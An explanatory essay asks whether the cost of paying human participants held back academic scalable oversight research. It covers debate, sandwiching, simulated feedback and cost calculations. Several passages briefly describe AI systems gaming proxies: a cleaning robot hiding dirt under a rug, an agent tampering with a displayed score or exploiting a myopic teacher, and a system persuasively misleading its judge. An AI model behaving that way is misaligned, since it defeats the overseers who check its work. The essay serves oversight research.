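# Cost of human-feedback experiments as a barrier to academic scalable oversight research

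## Scalable oversight and the claim that cost held it back

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system reliably when full human evaluation costs too much or is beyond the evaluator's ability. For example, nobody can read every line of a large program each time a model in training rewrites it, and a layperson may be unable to tell good medical advice from bad however long they study it. Researchers look for procedures that let a limited supervisor still get trustworthy results. Testing these procedures usually means paying people to take part in experiments. One explanation for the field's slow start is that academics could not afford these experiments.

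*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave scalable oversight its name and listed it among five practical research problems. The abstract says "scalable supervision", but the section on the problem uses "scalable oversight", which became the usual term. The paper's example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Its designers want to maximise something like the user's verdict after a few hours of close inspection. Training takes a great many attempts, and no user will spend hours on each, so the designers rely instead on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

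A computer can use signals like these at every step of training, but they don't always match the real goal. A robot trained only on visible dirt could hide the mess under the rug, and it has no reason to treat a stray cellphone differently from a stray candy wrapper. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would reveal that the robot had thrown away a phone, but only as often as the staff will tolerate the question. Amodei and colleagues therefore assumed that oversight is limited. The designers check the robot against the true objective a few times and against an imperfect proxy many times, and the robot has to learn when the proxy is reliable.

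By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the expense of supervision to the ability of the evaluators. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most skills relevant to the task. The office user could inspect every room if someone paid for the hours, but no amount of money can buy a competent evaluator for a system that outperforms everybody. Researchers therefore have to build a situation that resembles the problem while somebody still knows the right answer.

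### Who takes part in an experiment

Human feedback means the ratings, comparisons or corrections that people give to a system's outputs, which developers use to train or test it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat models, people choose between pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use those predictions to train the main model. Feedback is "on-policy" when it is about the outputs of the system being trained, and researchers cannot simply reuse it for another system. Simulated feedback comes from a known reward function or a scripted teacher instead of a person.

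In debate, two debaters argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still tell which case holds up under attack. Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer to the judge. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a design for testing any oversight technique. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text.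 Experts judge the result at the end of each round. If it is poor, the researchers revise the technique and run another round, which means paying the experts again. Some experiments avoid that expense by using an answer key, the correct answers stored in a dataset.

The non-experts and the judges are often crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit and pay through an online platform to do short tasks. Researchers can also hire a company to manage the whole process. Bowman and colleagues had Surge AI, a data-labelling startup, qualify, train and pay their participants. The number of judgments to buy depends on the desired statistical power, which is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Detecting a smaller effect with the same power requires more judgments.

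A model judge is a language model that replaces the human judge. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes AI-generated feedback as substantially more practical and cost-effective than human feedback, but notes that people often disagree with it. The three studies it cites found disagreement of up to 10%, 46% and 22%, so using a model judge to save money may make results less valid, to a degree that varies considerably with the task.

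### Christiano's claim

The cost explanation seems to be slightly older than the name "scalable oversight". Paul Christiano, later a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, gave it in *Efficient feedback*, a blog essay about what he called AI control. In Arbital's copy, he writes that the cost of involving people "already seems to be a serious obstacle to concrete research" in much of the field. He repeats in the conclusion that the cost was getting in the way of experiments with scalable approaches that need extensive feedback from users.

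His reasoning starts from image classification, where researchers label a set of pictures once and train any number of models on it. But when a question-answering system learns from ratings of its own answers, each new model needs new ratings because different models give different answers. A model's answers also change as it learns, so a single model may need several rounds of ratings.

The essay's best example is a system that learns to explain its own behaviour. The number of possible explanations is enormous, the useful one may depend on the algorithm doing the explaining, and a machine's explanations may look very unlike a person's, so a collection of human-written explanations would be little help. Christiano knew of no work that used supervised learning to produce such explanations, and he thought the expense of feedback was a primary reason. He expected many further problems once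 somebody tried, but he thought the lack of training data made it hard even to begin, except in toy cases.

This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from someone close to the work, but it is thin. The essay gives no prices and describes no experiment that someone planned and then dropped for lack of money. The obstacle it describes would face anyone, not just universities. Christiano did have something like an academic's view of the matter, since *Concrete Problems* lists his affiliation as UC Berkeley and a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, supported his blog.

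The essay probably dates from autumn 2015, though Arbital's copy is undated. Christiano's index of his posts, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists it between "Mimicry and meeting halfway" and "Abstract approval-direction", which Taylor (2016) dates to 19 September and 28 November 2015. The index is not in strict date order, because a post from 5 December comes well before both. But it omits the three posts from January to April 2016 that Taylor cites, which suggests that Christiano compiled it around the end of 2015. It seems fairly safe to date the essay before *Concrete Problems* (June 2016).

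### Two meanings of "expensive"

People who say that human feedback is expensive may mean that oversight is expensive, which is the problem under study, or that experiments are expensive, which is an obstacle to studying it. The two claims are easy to confuse, but *Efficient feedback* makes both and distinguishes between them. Christiano wanted cheaper feedback because the cost might limit the use of interaction-heavy methods in the long run, and because cheaper feedback would let researchers study those methods now. He took the present difficulty as evidence that the long-run problem was real.

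Another of his essays, *AI control on the cheap*, deals with the cost of oversight itself. Christiano imagines an overseer who spends several hours evaluating a decision that the system made in a minute. Paying for that on every decision would be hopeless, so he suggests doing it rarely and correcting for the rarity. Let R be a cheap reward signal and A the overseer's careful score. The system receives R on every trial. On a randomly chosen fraction ε of trials the overseer also works out A, and the system receives an extra (A − R)/ε. The average reward is then

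R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A,

so on average the system trains on the careful score. If an evaluation takes three hours and ε is one in a thousand, the overseer spends about eleven seconds per decision. The price is noise: for a given decision the variance of the reward is (A − R)² × (1/ε − 1), which explodes as ε shrinks unless R is already close to A. Christiano's refinement is to replace R with a model that learns to predict A, and to consult the overseer less often as the predictions improve.

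None of this establishes what it would cost a university group to run a study. The same is true of much of the later literature that uses the word "expensive". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, calls it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise models on every task they perform, but that remark is about deployment. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compare ways of choosing which pairs of outputs to show annotators when the annotation budget is tight, and their best method uses pairings based on Swiss-system tournaments. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report that RLHF learns much more from each human choice with their algorithm, which updates the models as choices come in and tracks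 its uncertainty about the reward. Both papers show that researchers are still working on the cost of feedback, but they are weak evidence that this cost kept anybody out of the field.

Either of the two costs can also be high while the other is low. *Concrete Problems* proposed experiments that study expensive oversight for almost nothing by hiding a video game's score from the learning system most of the time. Conversely, in a debate experiment on questions from a dataset with an answer key, the researcher can check the judges' answers for free but still has to pay the judges.

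### How little work there was

Several people close to the field remarked on how little experimental work existed. Around 2016 Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI kept a reading list, the *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, which includes the question of whether cheaper proxies could replace expensive human feedback. It describes a 2014 paper about learning reward functions as "one of the few such papers". Cotra thought in 2021 that work on aligning models more capable than their supervisors had only just become possible, and mostly in industry laboratories. A year later Bowman and colleagues found "relatively little empirical work to date" on scalable oversight and described sandwiching as still untested. They named two exceptions, Wu and colleagues (2021) and Saunders and colleagues (2022), both from OpenAI. Their own study came mainly from Anthropic.

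These accounts are impressions, and none of the writers counted papers. Cotra and Bowman's team were also arguing for more of the work they found missing. Still, the accounts agree, and six years is a long time for a problem that its proposers had presented as ready for experiments.

The sources do not agree that cost held back scalable oversight research. The first difficulty Bowman and colleagues name is that systems that broadly exceed human abilities did not yet exist, and Cotra's explanation also centered on capable models. The InstructGPT paper describes earlier alignment research as "rather abstract", citing theoretical results, small synthetic domains and models trained on public language datasets. That description could fit either explanation, since researchers might work on theory and toy domains because they could not pay for human feedback or equally because they had no model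 worth supervising.

### What each explanation predicts

A constraint is binding, in the economist's sense, if loosening it alone would have produced more work. An experiment might need money, a suitable dataset and a capable model. For a researcher who lacks both the money and the model, funding is a real obstacle, but a grant alone would achieve little. Christiano's remark establishes at most that cost was an obstacle. Determining whether it was the binding one requires evidence of what happened when conditions changed.

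| Binding constraint | What should have happened | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of people | Cheap versions of the experiments flourish early; grants release the rest | Cheap versions find few takers; groups with money still run few experiments |
| Datasets | Work follows the release of suitable question sets, at rich and poor institutions alike | Suitable datasets lie unused for years |
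| Capable models | Work follows access to such models | Work stays rare long after access opens, or picks up before it |

Most of the early work came from companies, which fits both the cost explanation and the model explanation, because companies could pay labelers and also had the models. The InstructGPT paper reports that the cost of making its models more aligned was modest relative to pretraining, the initial and most expensive stage of training. An expense that would use up a university grant may be minor for a firm that has already paid for pretraining.

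Model judges make the cost and model explanations even harder to tell apart. If academic experiments multiply once a language model can do the judging, the increase would fit both explanations, because judgments became cheap but a capable model also had to exist first. The inference in the first row of the table can also fail. Researchers might ignore a cheap version because it teaches them little about the problem they care about, in which case its neglect isn't evidence about whether they could have afforded the real one.

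The more useful cases are those in which one constraint was absent and the others remained. For example, a debate between two people needs no language model. It needs two debaters, a judge and some questions with known answers, and researchers could have paid for all of these in 2016.

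## Research that used simulated feedback instead of people

The first experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed for scalable oversight needed no human participants. If the cost of paying participants held academics back, we would expect them to have worked on this part of the problem first.

### The experiments of 2016

Amodei and colleagues turned the office robot's predicament into an exercise called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that is learning) acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. One complete attempt, such as a single game, is an episode. The semi-supervised version works like this:

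1. The researcher picks an environment that already computes a reward, such as a video game with a score.
2. The agent plays many episodes but sees the reward on only some of them. In the paper's example it sees a random 10%.
3. The agent learns from every episode, with or without a visible reward.
4. The researcher scores the agent on the reward from all the episodes, including those where the agent couldn't see it.

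A baseline agent ignores the 90% of episodes without reward labels, which usually makes learning very slow. The challenge is to use those episodes well enough to learn almost as fast as an agent that sees every reward. For example, the agent could learn to predict the reward from what happens on the screen and use its predictions in place of the missing rewards. It could also use the unlabelled episodes to learn how the environment behaves. Amodei and colleagues were most interested in a variant in which the agent chooses which moments to ask about.

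"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests starting with cartpole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, because the reward is so simple that success is quite likely. The next step is Atari games, where an agent playing Space Invaders might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen questions about frames in which an enemy ship blows up. After that comes a task with a much more complex reward, preferably in the real world, such as robot locomotion or industrial control. People enter only at this last stage, when a person could supply the rewards directly if the agent had learned to manage on very little feedback.

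University groups were well placed to do the early stages of this research. In Arbital's copy of *Efficient feedback*, Christiano describes active learning (choosing which cases to ask about) and semi-supervised learning as standard topics in machine learning. He expected research on scarce feedback to continue that older work.

### Hidden rewards and rewards at a price

Academics responded within months. In December, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) published *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, which presented what they believed was the first practical algorithm for the problem that worked with large neural networks. They credited *Concrete Problems* and an essay by Christiano with discussing the idea earlier. All five researchers were at Berkeley, though one also worked at OpenAI.

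Finn and colleagues hid the reward in certain situations instead of at random. Their agent sees its reward in a narrow set of conditions, as a robot might in a laboratory with a supervisor present, and then must act in a wider set where it sees none. In one task, a simulated cheetah-like robot gets a reward for jumping a 0.2-metre wall and must learn to clear a 0.5-metre wall without any reward.

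Their method first trains the agent in the ordinary way where the reward is visible, and records its behaviour there. In the new conditions it then alternates between two steps. It infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, and it adjusts the agent to earn more of that inferred reward. Earlier methods of this kind learned from a human expert's demonstrations. Here the agent's own past attempts replaced the expert, so the experiment involved no people. The success rates cover a range of conditions, from familiar to new:

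| Simulated task | Trained only where the reward was visible | Finn and colleagues' method | Trained with the reward visible everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Moving a two-joint arm to a target | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| The same arm, finding the target in an image | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Jumping a wall | 56% | 79% | 86% |

The method beat the ordinary agent on all four tasks. On two of them it also beat an agent that could always see the true reward, apparently because the inferred reward guided the agent toward the goal better. A simpler approach, which fits a model to predict the reward, reached only 29% on the obstacle task. Finn and colleagues averaged only three runs on most of the tasks, so the percentages are rough.

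Researchers in Montreal and Oxford took up the variant in which the agent decides when to ask. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which they had first presented at a workshop in 2016, gave the agent a bill for its questions. At every step it chooses an action and also chooses whether to look at the resulting reward. It earns the reward either way, but each look costs c. The simplest case is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The expected loss over n rounds, compared with playing the best machine throughout and never looking, is

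Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − R + cQ) ],

where the sum runs over the rounds, μ* is the best machine's average payout, R is the payout in that round, and Q is 1 if the agent looked and 0 if it didn't. When looking is free, the worst-case regret of the best strategy grows in proportion to n^(1/2). When looking costs money, it grows in proportion to n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, and leaving constants aside, that is the difference between 1,000 and 10,000. Two nearly equal machines cause the trouble. In the ordinary problem an agent loses very little by playing the slightly worse one while it finds out which is which, but here it pays the full c for every look. The best plan is to look for a while and then stop for good, because information is worth less as fewer rounds remain.

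Krueger and colleagues also tested agents in tiny worlds, including a chain of ten states, a four-by-four grid and a Y-shaped corridor. In the corridor, the agent has to pass through most of the states whatever it does, so querying their rewards is wasteful. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), Schulze and Evans at Oxford continued the work, again in small worlds, and said they wanted to reduce human labour.

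This work represents the expense of human feedback as a number in an equation. That is enough to study when a question is worth asking, and it let the researchers vary the expense. A Future of Life Institute grant supported the 2016 work, so at least one group with money for AI safety research worked on a version of the problem that needed no human participants.

### Scripted teachers

A larger body of academic work came from robotics, where researchers infer a reward function from a person's choices between short clips of a robot, much as in RLHF. They spend most of their effort on choosing questions so that a few answers are enough.

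In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), Bıyık and Sadigh at Stanford developed a way to choose several questions at once. They tested it on simulated robot tasks and then ran a study with human users. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues simulated the person's answers by adding random noise to a true reward function. Their tests included a driving task and a robot that tosses an object into a basket. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues pointed out that many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Their method avoids questions that only help to tell those functions apart, because such questions waste the user's time.

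At Berkeley, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a standard test, *B-Pref*, that uses simulated human feedback. They considered real human input ideal but "prohibitive", because it would make comparing algorithms too slow. In one of their comparisons the learner could ask 2,000 questions, and they generally repeated each experiment ten times, so testing one algorithm on one task with people would take 20,000 answers. With simulated feedback, they ran everything on a single graphics card and eight processor cores.

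Their benchmark has two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. Six scripted teachers choose between clips, and each works from the true reward:

| Teacher | How it chooses between two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Usually picks the better clip, and more reliably when the gap is large |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10% of its answers at random |
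| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The stochastic teacher chooses between two clips using a standard formula from the study of paired comparisons. If the clips have total rewards A and B, it picks the first with probability e^A / (e^A + e^B). It therefore picks the better clip 73% of the time when the rewards differ by one point, and 95% of the time when they differ by three. The myopic teacher gives a reward ten steps before the end of the clip about a third as much weight as one at the end.

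The two leading algorithms did fairly well when the teacher was always right, or when it could skip a question or call a tie. They often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers, which give wrong answers. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the algorithms did better with teachers that skipped questions or called ties than with one that was always right. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common remedy for unreliable training labels, but it didn't help.

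Their remark about human input is decent evidence for the cost explanation, since it comes from a university group describing its own choice. But they were mainly concerned about time, and they gave another reason for using scripts. Nobody knows a real person's reward function, so a researcher who trains an agent on a person's answers has no true score to compare it with. Free, unlimited human feedback would not have solved that problem. Bıyık and Sadigh's user study also shows that a university robotics group could recruit some people when it wanted to. The use of scripts therefore doesn't prove that academics couldn't afford human feedback.

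### Counting the papers

A yearly count of academic papers on scalable oversight since 2016 would be ideal, but the available counts either cover a broader topic or start later.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) came closest to counting work on the 2016 problems. Toner and Acharya, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by their citations. They searched for groups in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword from their list, then read samples to remove irrelevant groups. "Scalable supervision" was on the list, but none of the eight remaining groups was about it.

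Three of the groups were about reward learning, with 2,252, 1,352 and 435 papers. Toner and Acharya estimated what share of each was relevant, but their report gives two different figures for two of the groups, so the total is roughly 2,500 to 2,900 relevant papers. Nearly all of this work on learning from people was about robots, and much of it had aims other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The three most-cited papers date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, so this literature was well established before anyone spoke of scalable oversight.

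The lack of a separate scalable oversight group on a citation map is weak evidence that the topic was small. The map could easily include fifty papers on scalable oversight in a group of several thousand on general reinforcement learning, without showing them separately.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a related project, counts much more. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of AI research. ETO's definition, given in *How we define AI safety tools*, covers explainability, bias and robustness to unusual inputs. It normally excludes research agendas, so *Concrete Problems* would probably not qualify. In the table in ETO's *AI safety*, academic institutions take the first six places for 2019 to 2024, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles and Tsinghua with 588. Academics were clearly able to publish on safety in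 this broad sense, but the totals don't show how many of them worked on oversight.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences from their titles and abstracts. The model marked 2,328 as safety papers, and 164 of those, or 7%, as scalable oversight. The yearly totals for all safety topics were small at first: 9 papers in 2019, 26 in 2020, 31 in 2021 and 48 in 2022, or 114 over the four years. If the overall share of 7% held in those years, about eight of the 114 were on scalable oversight.

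This fits the impression among people in the field that little work was done before 2023, but the count starts three years after *Concrete Problems*, so it misses the first response to that paper. It also excludes workshop papers (such as the 2016 version of Krueger and colleagues' paper), preprints and blog posts, where a good deal of safety research appears. Because the 164 papers come from companies as well as universities, the count can't show whether academics in particular avoided this research.

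### Scarce feedback and feedback beyond the judge's ability

Early discussions treated two problems together. A Future of Life Institute profile of Christiano, from his time as a PhD student at Berkeley, begins with the difficulty of evaluating machines that understand the world better than people do, then turns to semi-supervised learning, which addresses a different problem. Later researchers have tended to separate the two. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts learning from human feedback in one category and scalable oversight in another. The scalable oversight category covers cases where directly evaluating the outputs is impossible or impractical, and its examples include debate.

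When feedback is scarce, the judge's answers are good but infrequent. A computer can reproduce this faithfully by using the true reward in place of the judge's careful verdict. The researcher only has to decide how often the agent sees the reward.

When the work is beyond the judge's ability, more of the judge's time may not help. The mistake teacher is wrong one time in ten, at random, so asking it the same question three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 90% to about 97%. But a layperson who can't tell good medical advice from bad will probably give the same wrong answer three times. A real judge may also be wrong because the system has found a persuasive way to mislead them, whereas the mistake teacher reverses one answer in ten whatever the agent does.

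Programmers can also script feedback with a systematic weakness. The myopic teacher has one, which an agent could exploit by behaving well only at the end of each clip. Amodei and colleagues suggested an Atari game in which the agent could tamper with the score on the screen without changing the real score. Such experiments can test whether an agent exploits a particular blind spot and whether a particular remedy stops it. They can't settle whether debate helps people judge better, because that depends on which arguments people find convincing and which errors they catch, and a programmer who scripts the judge has to assume both. To study this, researchers needed real people or, much later, language models, which at least react to arguments in ways nobody scripted.

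University groups began work on the first problem, scarce feedback, within months and were still publishing on it eight years later, mostly with simulated answers, so it is wrong to say that this work stalled. This is roughly what the cost explanation predicts when a cheap version of an experiment exists. But it doesn't strongly favor that explanation, because the work also suited existing interests in robotics and came with ready-made simulators and a true score for measuring progress. Christiano had hoped that researchers would pick subjects closer to AI control, such as training systems to explain themselves, but free simulated feedback wasn't available for those.

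"Stalled" may still be a fair description of work on the second problem. Cost could plausibly explain the stall, since there is no free substitute for the judge, but only if the real experiment was too expensive for a university. The work on scarce feedback could lower that expense only in part. An algorithm that learns from 200 answers instead of 2,000 saves a lot of money when the judges are competent, but it doesn't make an incompetent judge's answers correct.

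## What a human-feedback experiment costs

Before language models could judge arguments, researchers testing whether debate helps a poorly informed judge had to pay people to judge debates. The cost of such an experiment depends mainly on the number of judgments and how long each one takes. There are other expenses too, and researchers may have to pay for the whole experiment more than once.

### The parts of the bill

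A rough formula is

Cost = V × [ N × (t/60) × w × (1 + f) / (1 − d) + T + E + C + R ],

with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Usable judgments |
| t | Minutes per judgment |
| w | Hourly pay |
| f | The platform's fee, as a share of pay |
| d | Share of the paid judgments that the researcher discards |
| T | Paid training for participants |
| E | Experts who check the answers |
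| C | Computing |
| R | Researchers' time, including ethics review |
| V | Versions of the experiment that the researcher runs before the design works |

Researchers discard data because some participants guess or rush. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that people paid per example have a reason to cut corners, and that some have a chatbot do the work. Researchers usually mix in questions with known answers and drop participants who fail them, but by then they have already paid for those participants' time.

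Expert checking costs nothing if the questions come with an answer key, but otherwise it can cost more than everything else in the experiment. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour for each of 100 answers, the checking costs $5,000. Ethics review costs little money, but a university researcher usually has to wait for a committee's approval before paying anyone.

V multiplies the whole cost. If the judges misread the instructions, the researcher has to rewrite them and recruit new judges, because the old ones have already seen the questions. The formula overstates the cost of a mistake that a small pilot reveals. It also repeatedly counts some work that carries over from one version to the next, such as building the website.

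Academics were unhappy about platform fees at about the time Amodei and colleagues named the problem. Amazon Mechanical Turk was a marketplace for short online tasks, popular with social scientists, until it closed on 30 September 2026. Its *Pricing* page lists a fee of 20% of pay, plus another 20% for any task that ten or more people complete. The surcharge took effect in July 2015, according to Engadget's *Amazon makes it more expensive to get people to do stuff for you* (2015). The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Mechanical Turk Quadruples Survey Fees* (2015) covered the reaction, and its title implies that the earlier fee was 10%. Some academics hoped for an exemption.

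A researcher affected by the whole increase paid 27% more, or $1.40 instead of $1.10 for every dollar of pay. That increase would be unlikely to end a line of research. A debate study could often avoid the surcharge anyway. Unlike a survey, which puts the same questions to hundreds of people, it can post each debate as a separate task and show it to a handful of judges.

### How many judgments a study needs

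Suppose one group of judges reads debates, another group reads a single adviser's case, and the researcher wants to know which group picks the right answer more often. The standard formula for comparing two accuracies is

n per group = (z for significance + z for power)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

Here p1 and p2 are the two accuracies, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgment. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for 5% significance (a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none) and 0.84 for 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

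To detect a rise from 60% to 70%, the researcher needs

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353 judgments per group.

To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, the number is

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470 per group.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments, because the difference is squared.

A judge who earns $15 an hour and takes 15 minutes to read a debate costs $3.75 per judgment, or $5 with a platform fee of one third of pay. With two groups, the study of a ten-point rise costs about $3,500 and the study of a five-point rise about $14,700. If debate raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, the study would need only 79 judgments per group and cost $790.

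A researcher with little money risks running a study that is too small. With 353 judgments per group, a real improvement of five points would reach significance only about 28% of the time. The researcher would probably spend $3,500 and learn only that the effect, if there is one, isn't huge. Adding a third group of judges who answer without help, which shows whether debate is better than nothing, raises the cost by half.

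### Several judgments from one person

These numbers assume that every judgment is independent evidence. In practice some people are careful and others are easily persuaded, so several judgments from one person tell the researcher less than the same number from different people. The correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments each person makes and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The researcher multiplies the required sample by it. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and nothing changes. If ρ is 1, everyone is either always right or always wrong, and 15 judgments from one person are worth no more than one.

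*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether AI agents obey websites' rules against automated copying, and included a similar test on people for comparison. The 180 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, were each paid a flat $9 for 20 to 40 minutes, a total of $1,620 before fees. Each participant decided whether to copy 15 websites, so each of the six conditions had 30 people and 450 decisions. If ρ was 0.1, a value chosen here only for illustration, the design effect was 2.4 and the 450 decisions were equivalent to about 188 independent ones. At 80% power, a researcher could expect to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points with 450 independent decisions per condition, but would need a difference of about 14 points with 188. On sites that forbid copying, participants complied 49% of the time after a neutral instruction and 65% after a strong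 legal warning, a difference of 16 points, so the test was large enough for its main result.

Taking only one judgment from each person would remove the problem, but training makes that expensive. Suppose each judge first needs 15 minutes of paid training, which costs another $5, and ρ is again 0.1. The study of a ten-point rise then costs about $7,100 with one judgment per person, $5,600 with three and $9,000 with fifteen. If the same people instead judge under both conditions, the differences between careful and careless judges largely cancel, but judges may carry habits from one condition to the other.

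The table totals these items for judges who make five judgments each. The figures are illustrative and leave out researchers' salaries, computing, and pay for experts and any human debaters.

| | Rise from 60% to 70% | Rise from 60% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgments at $5 each | $3,530 | $14,680 |
| Allowing for five judgments per person, ρ = 0.1 | $4,950 | $20,550 |
| With 15 minutes of paid training per person | $5,940 | $24,660 |
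| With one participant in ten discarded | $6,600 | $27,400 |
| Three full versions of the study | $19,800 | $82,200 |

A realistic study therefore costs almost twice the figure from the simple calculation, and more than five times that figure if the researcher has to run the full study three times. The price also depends heavily on the effect size, which nobody knows in advance.

### What it cost to train on human feedback

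These bills are for testing, where the number of judgments a researcher pays for depends on the precision required. When developers train a system on human feedback, the number depends on how much the system needs to learn, and it can be far larger. Three studies from before 2021 show how quickly the cost grew. The studies are old, but they were the best-known examples of human-feedback research when oversight experiments were scarce.

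*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. In this early form of RLHF, contractors picked the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long. Most robot tasks took 700 comparisons, and the games took 5,500. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

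"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates in a footnote that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labor at the US minimum wage. At that wage, the feedback for all seven games and eight robot tasks would have cost about $300, which a graduate student could have paid. Christiano and colleagues concluded that methods needing even less feedback would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labor. About two years earlier, Christiano had described the cost of feedback as a serious obstacle in an essay.

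The price was low largely because the task was quick to judge. A person can see in four seconds which of two robots is walking better, whereas reading a debate takes perhaps 15 minutes. At $5 per debate, 5,500 judgments would cost $27,500. Each result with human feedback also comes from a single run, whereas the results with simulated feedback are averages of three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short.

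The experiments also confirmed that feedback has to be collected throughout training. Agents trained on simulated feedback sometimes learned bizarre behavior when all of it was collected at the start. In Pong, for example, an agent might learn to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Christiano had described this difficulty in his essay.

Text required more human feedback. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It learned to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style from 5,000 human judgments of which of four continuations was best. For summaries, they used 60,000 judgments in a single training run. They trained several models on each of two datasets, so the whole project must have needed many more. Each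 run also used two million practice texts.

The summarization models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the original. The labelers liked this, probably because copying is easy to check and rarely introduces errors, but the researchers didn't want it. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, and with the labelers on fewer than half. The researchers blamed data quality, particularly the difficulty of checking labelers' work during training.

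Ziegler and colleagues give no dollar figures, but they describe two ways people's time added to the cost. Their label counts leave out quality-control questions and discarded work, which can outnumber the useful labels in a short training run. They also found it expensive to repeat training runs that used human labelers. Labels collected during training gave better summaries of news articles than labels collected in advance, but they warned that the gap was possibly "largely noise", because training runs vary a good deal and they hadn't repeated them.

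For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put much more human effort into trying to fix the quality problem. They hired labelers through a freelancing site and two labeling companies, gave them paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The labelers earned an hourly wage, so they had no reason to rush. Before each comparison, they wrote down their interpretation of each summary without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities but took time. The researchers built their own labeling website, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest labelers.

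On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the resulting models' summaries to those written by the original posters. The 64,832 comparisons took labelers thousands of hours, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days.

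Even at OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues left out one comparison because it was "prohibitively expensive." They had trained a model on labelers' choices between summaries. To test whether this was a good use of the labelers' time, they would have needed labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, then trained a second model to imitate those and compared the two. Without this test, they could show that training on human choices beat training on Reddit users' own summaries, but not how much of the advantage came from the method and how much from hours of careful paid work.

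| | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | 5,000 for a style, 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 |
| Labor | 30 minutes to 5 hours per task | Not reported | Thousands of hours |
| Computing | About a day on one GPU for a game | Two million practice texts per run | About 320 GPU-days for the larger model |
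| Work limited by cost | None mentioned | Repeated training runs | Equal labeler time spent writing summaries |

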